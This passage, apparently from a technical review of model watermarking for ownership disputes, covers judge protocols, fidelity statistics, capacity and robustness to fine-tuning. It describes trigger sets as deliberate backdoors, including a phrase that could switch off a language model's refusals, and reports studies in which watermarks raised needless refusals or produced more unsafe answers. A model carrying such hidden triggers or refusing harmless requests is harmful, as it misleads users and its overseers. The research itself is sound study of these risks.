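A judge can also test the evidence by running it on models developed independently of the claimant's. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges train these control models themselves and reject any evidence that flags any of them as a copy. A few controls are enough to catch the crudest false claims. If the evidence would flag half of all independent models, the probability that it flags none of five independently chosen controls is 1/32, or about 3%.

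Control models and dated records work best together. Without a date, a claimant could tailor the evidence to the suspect model alone, and the controls would not reveal this. If the record is older than the suspect model, the claimant could not have targeted that model specifically, so evidence rigged to match it should also match some of the controls.

A claimant who can bring many claims may learn enough about the controls to prepare evidence that avoids them. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of claims or making them expensive.

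One of Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models took 18 minutes to train, but no judge can afford to train a series of leading language models as controls. The judge would have to use other developers' models, many of which share an ancestor such as Llama. Where the weights are available, the judge can first check that the controls are unrelated with a test of descent like Zhu and colleagues'.

Innocent developers can also make their models less prone to shared mistakes by training them on adversarial examples. When Liu and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, the false claim's score fell from 94.3% to 32.5%, still above the average threshold of 29.0% for abstract images. The model's accuracy also fell, from 86.3% to 83.1%, and this training takes three to 30 times as long. It's unreasonable to expect every developer to train this way in case someone makes a false claim.

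### Showing the key, or proving without showing it

Private verification depends on a third party keeping the owner's key secret. Once the key is disclosed, the operator of a stolen model can train it to give different answers to the triggers, which makes the key useless for further verification.

The simplest remedy is to embed several trigger sets and reveal one set per dispute. By the earlier calculation, 20 triggers with ten possible labels can identify a damaged copy with a false positive rate below one in a million, so Adi and colleagues' 100 images could be split into five sets, enough for five disputes. The number of sets is limited by how many triggers a model can hold without losing accuracy.

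A zero-knowledge proof would remove that limit. It convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, such as the triggers that make it true. Adi and colleagues outline how it could work for their scheme:

1. The owner seals a large trigger set and publishes the seals.
2. A hash of the seals determines which triggers to open, about half of them. The owner can't choose the selection directly.
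3. Anyone can check that the opened triggers have wrong labels. This step needs a human eye, so the owner cannot do it inside the proof.
4. The owner then proves that the suspect gives the sealed answers to enough of the triggers that remain hidden.

The third step catches claimants who seal ordinary pictures with correct labels, which any good model would match. Each such picture has an even chance of being opened, so 20 of them would all stay hidden about once in a million attempts. A claimant can privately make new seals and try again, so the trigger set must be large enough that even a huge number of attempts would fail. Mistakes that many models share pass this step because their labels are wrong, but anyone can run the opened half on other models, which should expose a set full of them.

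Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues (2023), in *ZKROWNN*, built a working system for a white-box mark, which the verifier reads from a network's intermediate results on secret inputs. They tested it on two small image classifiers, each with a 32-bit mark in its first hidden layer:

| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One-time setup | 68 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Making the proof | 45 seconds | 11 seconds |
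| Size of the proof | about 127 bytes | about 127 bytes |
| Data needed to make the proof | 280 megabytes | 117 megabytes |
| Data needed to check the proof | 16 megabytes | 35 kilobytes |
| Checking the proof | 29 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |

The owner makes the proof once, and any number of people can then check it without contacting the owner. But making the proof is much harder than checking it. The digit classifier has fewer than 700,000 weights, yet Sheybani and colleagues ran short of memory on a machine with 128 gigabytes and had to calculate part of the first layer in advance. A language model with seven billion weights is about 10,000 times as large, and a mark in a deeper layer would be harder to prove.

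A trustworthy party must run the setup, because anyone who keeps the secret random values used in it can forge proofs. The system also takes the suspect model's weights as a public input, so it can't test a model that is available only through a service.

Sheybani and colleagues assume that the owner follows the protocol, so their system does not defend against false claims. As published, the calculation takes the key and the payload as private inputs and doesn't compare them with an earlier commitment. A dishonest claimant could pick any key, read 32 bits from any model and call them the payload. The proof would be valid, since the model does yield those bits under that key. Adi and colleagues avoid this by also requiring the owner to prove the opening of the seals.

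### A protocol for the judge

A judge could combine these defences as follows for a black-box trigger set:

1. Before hearing any claims, the judge publishes the rules. They fix the score, the threshold, the number of triggers per test and any repairs that the verifier may make to a suspect, such as restoring its output layer. The same rules apply to every claimant.
2. Before releasing a model, the owner asks the judge, or a registry that the judge trusts, for a trigger set. The registry draws the inputs and labels at random, and the owner may not change them.
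3. The owner embeds the mark and publishes a dated commitment to the owner's identity, the marked model, the triggers and the labels.
4. When a dispute arises, the owner names the suspect. The judge checks that the owner's record is older than the suspect and older than any record that its operator has published.
5. The judge picks a batch of unused triggers at random, and the owner opens only those.
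6. The judge chooses control models for the same task from developers with no connection to either party, and keeps the choice secret from the owner. The judge also fine-tunes a copy of the marked model, to confirm that the test can recognise one.
7. Using an ordinary customer account, the judge sends the triggers to the suspect, mixed with normal questions. The judge sends the same questions to the controls and the fine-tuned copy.
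8. If any control passes the threshold, the judge rejects the evidence. Otherwise the judge reports the suspect's score, the verdict, the calculated false positive rate and the scores of all the other models.

If the registry draws the labels, the binomial formula is valid again, because the randomness comes from someone with no stake in the result. The controls then mainly check for errors in the procedure. If the owner drew the key alone, the case depends much more on the controls. By the earlier formula for zero false positives, even 59 controls without a pass would only put an upper bound of about 5% on the false-positive rate.

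The second step is also the hardest to organise. Liu and colleagues point out that every owner would have to deal with the judge for every model, although few models will ever be in dispute. A registry holding many developers' triggers would also attract thieves. To reduce this risk, the owner and the registry could each contribute half of the randomness, sealing their halves before combining them. The registry could then delete its copy.

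The protocol doesn't work for every scheme. DAWN's triggers come from customers' questions, so nobody can draw them in advance. Liu and colleagues suggest that customers sign their questions, but a claimant could recruit a customer to submit prepared ones. Dataset inference relies on the claimant's training data, which the claimant may have altered before the judge became involved.

### Standards and courts

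The MPAI specification, now an IEEE standard, gives developers a common way to test watermarking methods. It is not a procedure for resolving ownership disputes. If the tester draws all the keys honestly, a scheme may do well in the tests and still be open to false claims.

Shao and colleagues' scheme includes a trusted verifier, but they acknowledge that there are "no mature legal provisions" for one yet. Sheybani and colleagues drew on legal scholars' proposals to use zero-knowledge proofs in other kinds of case, and designed their system so that expert witnesses could check a claim without learning the key. None of these papers cites a ruling in which a court relied on a model watermark. The Miqu and MiniCPM disputes produced no such ruling either, because both ended with public admissions.

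## Fidelity: what embedding costs the model

Fidelity is how closely a marked model performs like the same model without the mark. Every customer uses the marked version, so if embedding the mark degrades the model, the owner is worse off from the day of release, whether or not anyone copies it.

### Measuring the loss

The usual measure subtracts the marked model's performance from the unmarked model's:

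fidelity loss = P(M) − P(M′)

Here P is a score such as accuracy, M is the unmarked model and M′ the marked one. A negative result means the marked model did better. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* explains that this can be a real effect, because the extra loss term can make a network less likely to memorise its training examples. The comparison is harder when the owner embeds the mark during training, because an unmarked version of that model never exists. The owner has to train a second model without the mark, and two training runs produce slightly different models anyway.

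Papers often report that a mark has no noticeable impact. This usually means that the experiment did not detect a loss, which depends on the size of the experiment as well as on the mark. Adi and colleagues' unmarked classifier, for example, scored 93.42% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and the one marked from scratch scored 93.81%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.9342 × 0.0658 / 10,000 + 0.9381 × 0.0619 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0035

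or 0.35 percentage points. The marked model's lead of 0.39 points is only 1.1 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 1.07 points to a loss of 0.29, so the test shows neither harm nor benefit.

This calculation treats the two results as independent, but both models classified the same photographs. The standard error of the difference is therefore roughly √d / 10,000, where d is the number of photographs that exactly one model got right. Independent results would give d ≈ 1,200. If d were only 400, the standard error would be 0.20 points and the same lead would be borderline significant. Readers can't calculate d from the two accuracies, so papers should publish it.

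Even a precise comparison of two models applies only to those two, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so accuracy varies slightly between runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.2 points, the difference between one marked and one unmarked model has a standard deviation of 0.28 points from this source alone. Comparing the averages of five models of each kind reduces it to 0.13. Training a leading language model ten times for this purpose is impractical, but an owner who embeds the mark by brief fine-tuning can repeat that stage with several keys. The unmarked models should get the same fine-tuning without the watermark loss.

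In an equivalence test, the owner decides in advance how large a difference would matter, say half a point, and needs evidence that the true difference is smaller. The null hypothesis is that it is at least that large. If only a loss of accuracy matters, a one-sided test is enough. For the CIFAR-10 pair, the 95% upper limit on the loss is 0.18 points, so the marked model passes. It would fail the two-sided test because its advantage might exceed half a point. On CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 74.01% to 73.67%, the upper limit is 1.36 points. An ordinary significance test finds no difference there either, but the experiment can't rule out a loss of a whole point. Ruling out a loss of 0.1 points at CIFAR-10's accuracy would take about 330,000 test images, even if the two models scored exactly the same.

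*OpenStamp* (2026) describes a watermark for open-weight language models and concludes that it has "no meaningful impact" because the marked model's benchmark scores are "statistically indistinguishable" from the unmarked model's. One of its three benchmarks, ARC-Challenge, has 1,172 test questions. For a model that answers about half of them correctly, a loss of up to four percentage points could be statistically indistinguishable from zero if the two models' results were independent.

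### What an average can hide

*ForgetMark* (2026) bases its finding of minimal loss on the mean score across 18 tasks. A nine-point loss on one task would lower that mean by only half a point. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* therefore recommends also checking the loss on each task.

Much of the recent evidence on less visible damage comes from content watermarks. It applies only indirectly to marks in the weights, but it shows what accuracy can miss. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (Rieff, Staab et al., 2026) tested five such watermarks on medical questions. With SynthID, the accuracy of Phi-4-14B fell from 81.4% to 78.2%, while the share of questions it answered correctly but with flawed reasoning rose from 11.4% to 26.3%. Lingshu-7B, a medical model, lost only 2.1 points of accuracy, but the number of drugs, organisms and other entities it invented rose from 1.5 to 40.7 per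 100 questions. Another language model counted these errors. A physician who checked 650 outputs agreed with it well on invented entities but only moderately on misused terms. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which the text stays fluent but contradicts facts in the material the model was given.

Watermarking can also change what a model refuses. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, gave models harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Phi-3-Mini's rate of needless refusals rose by 14.2% with one watermark and 43.5% with another. Qwen2-7B refused fewer harmless requests but gave more unsafe answers. Because the two models' refusal rates moved in opposite directions, averaging them would partly hide both changes.

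The watermark with the larger effect on Phi-3-Mini was "distortion-free", which means that the probability of any single answer, averaged over all possible keys, is the same as without the mark. But a service uses particular keys, and with the distortion-free watermark that Verma and colleagues tested, a fixed key and random seed always produce the same answer to the same prompt. If an unmarked model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, about 90% of keys would make the marked model answer it correctly every time, and the other 10% would make it answer incorrectly every time.

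Benchmarks can also miss damage that affects only rare inputs. If a mark spoils one answer in 10,000, a benchmark of 1,000 questions has a 90% chance of missing every affected input, while a service that handles ten million requests a day would give about 1,000 bad answers daily. Evaluations should therefore include the inputs where the mark is most likely to do harm. *From Construction to Injection* (2025) includes accidental activation by ordinary questions among its criteria. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) confines a mark to one subject or language, such as French, and reports a negligible drop in accuracy on a separate French benchmark.

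Small losses may compound in tool use, where a model calls other software to complete a task. If each call succeeds 99% of the time, a task that needs 20 successful calls succeeds 82% of the time. At 98% per call, it succeeds 67% of the time. Rieff and colleagues did not test tool use and say it is unclear whether watermark damage grows or shrinks over several turns.

Accuracy also doesn't measure calibration, how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. A watermark that shifts probabilities could raise a model's confidence from 80% to 95% without changing any of its answers. Accuracy would stay the same, but anyone who used the confidence to decide which answers to check would miss more mistakes.

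### Triggers as deliberate errors

To watermark a model with a trigger set, the owner trains it to make certain errors. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *Explanation as a Watermark* that this leaves a backdoor in a product that other people rely on. Someone who discovers the trigger could use it to make the model give a chosen wrong answer, even if the watermark hardly affects ordinary accuracy.

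The harm an attacker can do by finding a trigger depends on what the trigger does. An attacker who finds one of Adi and colleagues' randomly labelled abstract images can make the model give a wrong answer only for that image. Other schemes use a pattern, such as a small patch reading "TEST", that makes the model give many different pictures the same wrong label. An attacker who found such a pattern in a traffic-sign classifier might be able to make it misread a real sign by putting the pattern on it. A secret phrase that makes a language model state its owner's name does little harm, but one that also switched off the model's refusals would be dangerous.

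Shao and colleagues propose a "harmless" alternative that keeps the answer to the trigger correct and puts the mark in the explanation of that answer. An explanation here is a list of scores for how much each part of an input contributed to the result. The verifier reads it in four steps:

1. Divide the trigger image into as many parts as the payload has bits.
2. Blank out random selections of parts, submit each altered image, and record the probability the model gives to the correct label.
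3. Fit a linear formula that predicts this probability from which parts were visible.
4. For each part, read a 1 if its coefficient is zero or more, and a 0 if it is negative.

The coefficients are

W = (AᵀA + cI)⁻¹Aᵀv

where each row of A records which parts were visible in one altered image, v lists the probabilities, I is the identity matrix, and c is a constant that keeps the estimates stable. During embedding, the watermark loss pushes each coefficient to the correct side of zero, while the task loss keeps the trigger's true label. The standard test needs the model's probabilities, though Shao and colleagues also tried a version that uses only labels.

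Embedding a 64-bit payload lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 90.54% to between 90.37% and 90.53%, depending on the trigger. The effect was clearer for GPT-2, an older language model. A 32-bit payload raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 43.33 to 46.97, or about 8%, and longer payloads raised it further.

Shao and colleagues also compare their method with ordinary trigger sets using a "harmless degree", which is accuracy on the test images and triggers together, scored against their true labels. These are the CIFAR-10 results for sets of 1,024 triggers and explanation marks of 1,024 bits:

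| Type of trigger | Test accuracy, trigger set | Test accuracy, explanation mark | Harmless degree, trigger set | Harmless degree, explanation mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 90.19% | 90.39% | 80.19% | 90.38% |
| Unrelated images | 88.14% | 90.01% | 77.93% | 90.00% |
| Images with added noise | 90.17% | 90.38% | 79.93% | 90.39% |
| Images with a patch | 90.03% | 89.04% | 79.79% | 89.05% |
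| Images with a black edge | 89.81% | 89.04% | 79.57% | 89.05% |

The explanation mark's lead of roughly ten points comes mostly from counting the triggers' prearranged answers as errors. Each trigger lowers the published score by a hundredth of a point, so 1,024 of them lower it by about 10.2 points, and an owner rarely needs that many. On ordinary test images, the explanation mark did better against three types of trigger and worse against two. The comparison therefore doesn't show that customers get worse answers from models marked with triggers.

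*StealthMark* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that outline structures in medical images, and turns the explanation into a QR code. In *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that predicted labels alone have too little capacity for a robust mark without some loss of accuracy. They use the model's several most likely outputs instead, which eases the trade-off but requires a service that reveals those outputs to the verifier.

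### Marks in the reasoning steps

In *Echoes within the Reasoning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) put the mark in a language model's reasoning steps to avoid harming its final answer. They tested how much each token matters by removing tokens one at a time, using three models and four sets of questions. Removing a token substantially reduced the probability of the correct answer for 26.5% of final-answer tokens but only 0.2% of reasoning tokens.

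Their method, BiCoT, nevertheless marks the most influential parts of the reasoning, so that a thief who damages the mark is likely to damage the reasoning too. In mathematics these are the digits. Training turns the hidden state at each digit towards a secret direction v, and keeps the states at other tokens at right angles to it. The watermark loss is

L_mark = (1/T) Σ_t [a_t |h_t − v|² + (1 − a_t)(h_t · v)²]

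where T is the number of tokens, a_t is 1 for a digit and 0 otherwise, and h_t is the token's hidden state, scaled to length one like v. Other loss terms preserve the model's ability to do its task and keep its next-token probabilities close to the original's.

To test a suspect model, the verifier sends ordinary questions and records the probabilities of 130 words sensitive to v. The verifier subtracts the median shift, which later fine-tuning may have caused, and compares what remains with the pattern v should produce. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detection rate was 100% for all four unaltered models and 94.55% for the main model after 8-bit quantization.

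Lu and colleagues measured fidelity on 15 benchmarks. The average is reassuring, but some of the individual results are not:

| Benchmark | Unmarked | Marked | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.20% | 72.37% | 0.83 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 86.80% | 85.20% | 1.60 |
| MRPC (recognising paraphrases) | 71.08% | 77.21% | −6.13 |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 76.99% | 71.62% | 5.37 |
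| Average of all 15 | 78.6% | 79.7% | −1.1 |

CoLA's test has 1,043 sentences. The published figures imply that the marked model got 80 sentences wrong that the original got right, and 24 right that the original got wrong. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million tries. The gain on MRPC is also too large to attribute to chance.

The comparison model was the original, without further training, so the gains may come from BiCoT's extra training and may hide some of the harm the watermark does to performance. Comparison with a model given the same training but without the watermark loss term would separate the two effects. The paper's ± figures don't measure how much results vary between training runs. For yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, the result is 0.8344 ± 0.3717, and 0.3717 is √(0.8344 × 0.1656), the standard deviation of individual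 answers scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

The 15 benchmarks also leave out GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems used to develop and test the mark. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Lu and colleagues disturbed the hidden states at important tokens. On average, the model kept 97.5% to 98.6% of its correct answers. They used only questions the model had already answered correctly, so they could not have detected any gains.

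Rieff and colleagues' results instead favor marking only the final answer. When they applied a content watermark only to the final answers of four reasoning models, they found essentially no damage. Marking the reasoning as well made the models repeat themselves and use terms less precisely. At the highest strength, outputs became 36% to 69% longer, although diagnostic accuracy barely changed. BiCoT changes the weights instead of the choice of words, so it may not have these effects. But a fair test of it should also examine the length and quality of the reasoning, because accuracy on short questions doesn't measure either.

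BiCoT's verifier also needs the probabilities of the 40 most likely tokens at each step. According to Lu and colleagues' survey, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek return at most 20. The method can't test a service that returns only text or hides the reasoning completely.

### A lossless mark beside the model

*Performance-lossless Black-box Model Watermarking* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) leaves the model unchanged and adds a small program to the service that answers customers' requests. The owner makes a trigger by adding a message authentication code to the end of a prompt. This code is a tag computed from the prompt and a secret key, and nobody without the key can feasibly forge it. The program checks every request for a valid tag. If it finds one, it returns a statement of ownership. Otherwise, it passes on the model's answer unchanged.

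Zhao and colleagues call a mark performance-lossless if nobody with a feasible number of queries and amount of computing time can distinguish the marked service from the unmarked one, except with negligible probability. Their proof relies on the two services differing only when a valid tag arrives. Anyone who found a difference without the key would therefore have forged a tag. With a 512-bit tag, an ordinary request would match by accident about once in 2⁵¹² tries. Checking a tag took about 0.014 milliseconds. (As printed, the definition also gives the tester access to the trigger generator. Someone with a valid trigger could simply submit it and see the ownership statement, so the proof must exclude triggers obtained this way.)

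Within these limits, "lossless" is accurate, and the guarantee covers rare inputs, refusals and calibration as well as average accuracy. But the term describes the service rather than the model, because the weights carry no mark. A leaked copy of the weights is therefore unmarked, and anyone who can inspect the service's software can remove the program.

The method is useful against a company that secretly passes customers' questions to someone else's model. If Claude's service had contained such a program, a tester might have sent a trigger to the supposed Kimi service and received Anthropic's ownership statement. But the tag would have needed to arrive intact, and a relaying company could break it by adding instructions or rewording the request. In the simplest version, the tag looks like a string of random words, which is easy to filter out. A disguised version hides the tag in natural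 text at one bit per token, so a 512-bit tag needs 512 tokens.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee conflicts with protection against distillation. A student model learns from the answers to ordinary questions, and the guarantee keeps those answers the same as an unmarked service's. The student can inherit a mark only if the mark changes some of those answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that owners who want this protection alter some customers' answers, as DAWN does, and accept some loss of performance.

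## Capacity: how much identity survives changes to the model

Payload length is the number of bits the owner writes into the model, while capacity is the number of bits of identity that a judge can still recover reliably after somebody has changed it. If an owner embeds 256 bits and later reads 256 bits from a stolen copy, but 26 of them are wrong and nobody knows which, the copy carries fewer than 256 bits of identity. A longer payload usually lowers the model's accuracy more, so an owner should embed no more bits than a claim will need, and that number depends on what happens to the copy.

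### The mark as a noisy channel

In their 2024 paper on capacity, Li and colleagues treat the mark as a noisy channel, the engineers' term for any connection, such as a radio link, that delivers messages with errors. The owner sends a payload m of L bits, a thief adds some change θ to the weights, and the judge reads m̂. The mutual information I(m; m̂) measures how many bits the reading reveals about the payload. The capacity is

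C(δ, L) = min over θ of [max over p(m) of I(m; m̂)]

The minimum covers every change that lowers the model's performance by at most δ, and the maximum covers every way of choosing payloads. C is therefore the information that survives the worst change a thief can make within that limit. It cannot exceed L, and it falls as δ grows because a thief who accepts a larger loss of performance has more changes to choose from.

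Suppose the change flips each bit with probability ε, independently of the others. Before the reading, a randomly chosen bit is completely uncertain, which counts as one bit of uncertainty. After the reading, the remaining uncertainty is

H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

This is 0 if the reading is always right and 1 if it is wrong half the time, like a coin flip. Each bit therefore delivers 1 − H(ε) bits of information. If ε_δ is the highest error rate a thief can cause at a cost of δ, the whole payload delivers

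C(δ, L) ≤ L × (1 − H(ε_δ))

For 256 bits read with 10% errors, H(0.1) is about 0.469, so the mark carries at most 256 × 0.531, or about 136 bits.

The loss is nearly half, even though only a tenth of the bits are wrong, because the judge doesn't know which ones. Counting the 2²⁵⁶ possible readings gives a similar answer. About 2¹¹⁸ of them lie within 26 errors of any given payload. At most 2¹³⁸ groups of that size fit without overlapping, so a judge could tell apart about that many payloads.

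Li and colleagues present the formula as an upper bound for any mark, and as exact when the scheme embeds and reads each bit independently. The claim of exactness is safer than the claim of an upper bound, because clustered errors are easier to predict and correct than scattered ones. A mark with clustered errors can therefore retain more information than the formula gives for the same error rate.

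### How long the payload has to be

An owner whose identity takes J bits adds redundancy to get a payload of L bits, as an error-correcting code does. Let F(L) be the performance lost by embedding L bits, and let Δ be the largest loss, compared with the unmarked model, at which a copy is still worth protecting. The minimal payload length is the smallest L for which

F(L) + (smallest δ at which C(δ, L) ≤ J) ≥ Δ

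The second term is the quality a thief must sacrifice to reduce the capacity to the length of the identity. If the two losses together reach Δ, a copy that escapes identification is too poor to matter. A longer payload raises both terms, but the first lowers the quality of every copy the owner sells.

Li and colleagues calculated this length for a 1,024-bit identity, a size they took from a digital signature standard. It is far more than an owner needs to name a customer, since 20 bits can number a million of them. They marked ResNet-50 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with six schemes. STDM is a variant of Uchida and colleagues' method that is harder to notice, and MTLSign reads its bits from hidden units' responses to triggers. The last three schemes in the table use trigger sets, in which each answer encodes three bits, so 1,500 bits take 500 triggers. Each entry gives the minimal payload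 and the accuracy lost by embedding it, in percentage points:

| Scheme | Copies up to 1% worse | Copies up to 2% worse | Copies up to 3% worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | 1,600 bits, 0.296 | 2,100 bits, 0.326 | 3,600 bits, 0.415 |
| STDM | 3,900 bits, 0.376 | at least 8,192 bits, 0.790 | at least 8,192 bits, 0.790 |
| MTLSign | 1,300 bits, 0.162 | 1,600 bits, 0.199 | 1,900 bits, 0.237 |
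| Pictures with added content | 1,500 bits, 0.130 | 1,900 bits, 0.165 | 4,100 bits, 0.355 |
| Exponential weighting | 1,800 bits, 0.156 | 2,800 bits, 0.243 | 5,000 bits, 0.433 |
| Frontier stitching | 1,450 bits, 0.124 | 1,850 bits, 0.158 | 2,800 bits, 0.249 |

By the capacity formula, a 1,600-bit payload can carry 1,024 bits if fewer than about 6.8% of its bits are wrong, and a 3,600-bit payload can carry the same number with just under 20% wrong. STDM, whose designers gave up capacity for stealth, does badly because small changes to the weights erase its bits while hardly affecting accuracy.

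The lengths are better supported than the accuracy losses. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test photographs, 0.296 points is about 30 photographs, and the smallest loss in the first column is about 12. The published error margins on the losses are also too narrow. They match the uncertainty in the length, converted into accuracy using a fitted line, and leave out the variation between trained models.

All these lengths are probably too short. Nobody can try every possible change, so Li and colleagues estimated the capacity from the errors that particular attacks caused. A more effective attack would cause more errors, so each estimate is an upper bound on the true capacity. To lower the bound, they assumed a thief who has the owner's key and uses it to write a different payload, with 10% of the training data available to repair the model. This attack damaged the mark more than fine-tuning or pruning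 did. When they gave the thief 20% or 30% of the data, the estimated capacity fell for every scheme.

Recovering all 1,024 bits is much harder than checking a payload the judge already has. Suppose a thief causes errors in 40% of a 1,600-bit payload. The capacity is then only about 46 bits, too few to recover the full identity. But 960 bits still match, and an unrelated model would match that many less than once in a hundred trillion tries.

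### Reading the mark many times

A thief has good reason to stop as soon as the watermark is misread, since every further change reduces the model's performance. The stolen model is then just past the point where the bits flip, and slightly different models may still give the right bits. This is why the majority vote that Li and colleagues suggest, described earlier, uses copies of the model with random noise added to the weights. Repeated readings of the model without noise would all contain the same errors.

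A judge who can see only the suspect model's outputs can't add noise to its weights, but can alter the triggers. Li and colleagues recorded how 10,000 random changes to the weights affected the watermark reading, found changes to the triggers that had the same effect, and trained a small network to generate more of these trigger changes.

Taking 100 readings reduced the minimum payload for Uchida and colleagues' scheme from 1,600 to 1,350 bits for copies up to 1% worse, and from 3,600 to 1,800 bits for copies up to 3% worse. For copies up to 2% worse, STDM needed about 4,200 bits instead of at least 8,192. The extra readings repair errors but add no independent evidence, as is also true of repeated payload bits.

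The published reductions in accuracy loss are less reliable. Repeated reading doesn't alter the embedding, so a payload of a given length should lower accuracy by the same amount as before. Yet a 1,600-bit mark under Uchida and colleagues' scheme lowers accuracy by 0.296 points in the original results and by 0.199 points in the results with repeated reading. Based on the original results, shortening the payload from 3,600 to 1,800 bits would reduce the loss from 0.415 points to about 0.31, whereas the published figure is 0.249.

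Li and colleagues also tried training the model so that its mark withstands the noise. This increased the capacity further but usually lost more accuracy than it saved. For MTLSign at 1%, the minimal payload stayed at 1,250 bits while the accuracy loss rose from 0.156 to 0.233 points. They recommend leaving the embedding as it is and repeating only the reading.

### Score against damage

The claim that a mark "survives fine-tuning" is hard to use unless the reader knows how much fine-tuning there was and what it did to the model. It is more informative to plot the score against the performance lost, with a separate line for each kind of change. The owner hopes that the score stays above the threshold until the model is no longer worth stealing.

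Early papers seldom gave such curves, and most researchers tested their own scheme against a few changes they had chosen themselves. In work presented in 2022, Lukas and colleagues tested eleven schemes for image classifiers against a common set of removal methods drawn from a survey of 29. Some methods altered the inputs, others altered the model, and others trained a new model on the original's answers. The owner and the thief could each choose the best settings for their side. None of the eleven schemes withstood every method, though most of their designers had tested them and reported that they were robust. No single published method removed every mark, but combinations of methods did.

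Later tests on open-weight language models gave a similar result. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, studied changes that ordinary users make without intending to remove a mark. They marked Llama-2-7B in several ways, changed it, and had it write 100 passages of 200 tokens. The table gives the share of passages detected at a 5% false positive rate, with perplexity in brackets. The distilled mark is a content watermark that the model has learned to produce by itself.

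| Change to the model | Distilled mark | GaussMark | Christ and colleagues' mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% (6.6) | 99% (7.5) | 98% (7.5) |
| 4-bit quantization | 98% (6.6) | 97% (8.0) | 99% (8.6) |
| Pruning half the weights | 100% (8.4) | 97% (10.5) | not tested |
| Equal merger with the unmarked original | 50% (7.7) | 68% (12.0) | 93% (7.5) |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% (4.6) | 66% (5.8) | 51% (5.9) |
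| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% (5.7) | 48% (7.7) | 24% (7.1) |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% (5.5) | 29% (7.1) | 23% (7.0) |

Quantization and pruning are designed to preserve the model's behaviour, and they also preserve the mark. Fine-tuning on general web text lowers the score much more, without worsening perplexity. The model may have lost abilities that perplexity doesn't measure, but these results are still a problem for any scheme that relies on removal damaging the model. Christ and colleagues' mark, in the last column, looks strong under merging because it sits in an extra component that Llama models don't normally have, but this also makes it easy to remove.

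Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that no current method is durable enough, because they want every passage to be recognisable. But an owner trying to identify a model can combine many passages. If GaussMark's signal adds up across answers as it does within one, about 40 answers from the model fine-tuned for 2,500 steps on web text would give a detection rate near 98% at a false positive rate of one in a million. The estimate is rough because it is based on a rate measured on only 100 passages.

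Gloaguen and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakens a mark most in the subject of the new training data, so a judge should also question a specialised model about other subjects. This may help to explain the results of *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, which confines its mark to one subject. In tests on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, its method was the only one of three to survive every change tried.

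More training during embedding also helps the mark survive fine-tuning, but it takes much more compute. In an experiment with a small GPT-2 model, Gloaguen and colleagues taught the mark with about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detection rate at 1% false positives was 63%, compared with 47% for the version taught with 40 million tokens.

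Newer schemes have improved on these results, but changes to the model still weaken their marks. Zhao and colleagues report that MarkTune's detection rate on Qwen3-4B, at 1% false positives, fell from 96.4% to 83.8% after pruning a fifth of the weights, 75.4% after 8-bit quantization and 58.4% after merging. *OpenStamp* kept more of its signal than GaussMark and two other marks when its developers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, but all four weakened. With the scheme in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, merging restored some of the signal that fine-tuning had erased, so the merged model was always easier to detect than the fine-tuned one alone.

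### What a certificate guarantees

An experimental curve covers only the changes that researchers tested. A certified mark comes with a proof that the test will succeed after any change to the weights up to a stated size. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) gave what they believe was the first such proof for trigger sets.

Their method also adds noise to the weights. The verifier makes many copies of the suspect model, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, and takes the median of the copies' trigger scores. If a thief moves the weights by a distance of at most r (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the new median is at least as high as the Φ(−r/σ) quantile of the original scores. For r = σ, this is the 16th percentile. So if 84% of the noisy copies of the marked model give at least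 90% of the prearranged answers, no change of distance σ or less can bring the median below 90%.

*Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model. The owner keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a private classifier that tells cats from dogs, and trains the released model to generate normal-looking pictures that this classifier assigns to the wrong animal. To test a suspect model, the verifier adds noise to its weights, generates pictures from ordinary prompts, since the scheme has no secret trigger, and counts how often the classifier makes the planned mistake. A statistical test compares this rate with that of an unmarked model.

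Some layers change more than others during fine-tuning, so Qi and colleagues give those layers more noise, both when embedding the mark and when testing for it. The certificate measures a change in units of that noise. If δ_l is the change to layer l and σ_l is the layer's noise level, the guarantee holds whenever

√(Σ |δ_l|² / σ_l²) ≤ R

where R is the certified radius. The unmarked model has an FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, of 25.23. Lower is better.

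| Relative noise | FID | Successful verifications | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 25.91 | 100% | 1.48 |
| 1.2 | 26.54 | 93.8% | 1.68 |
| 1.4 | 26.96 | 84.7% | 1.43 |

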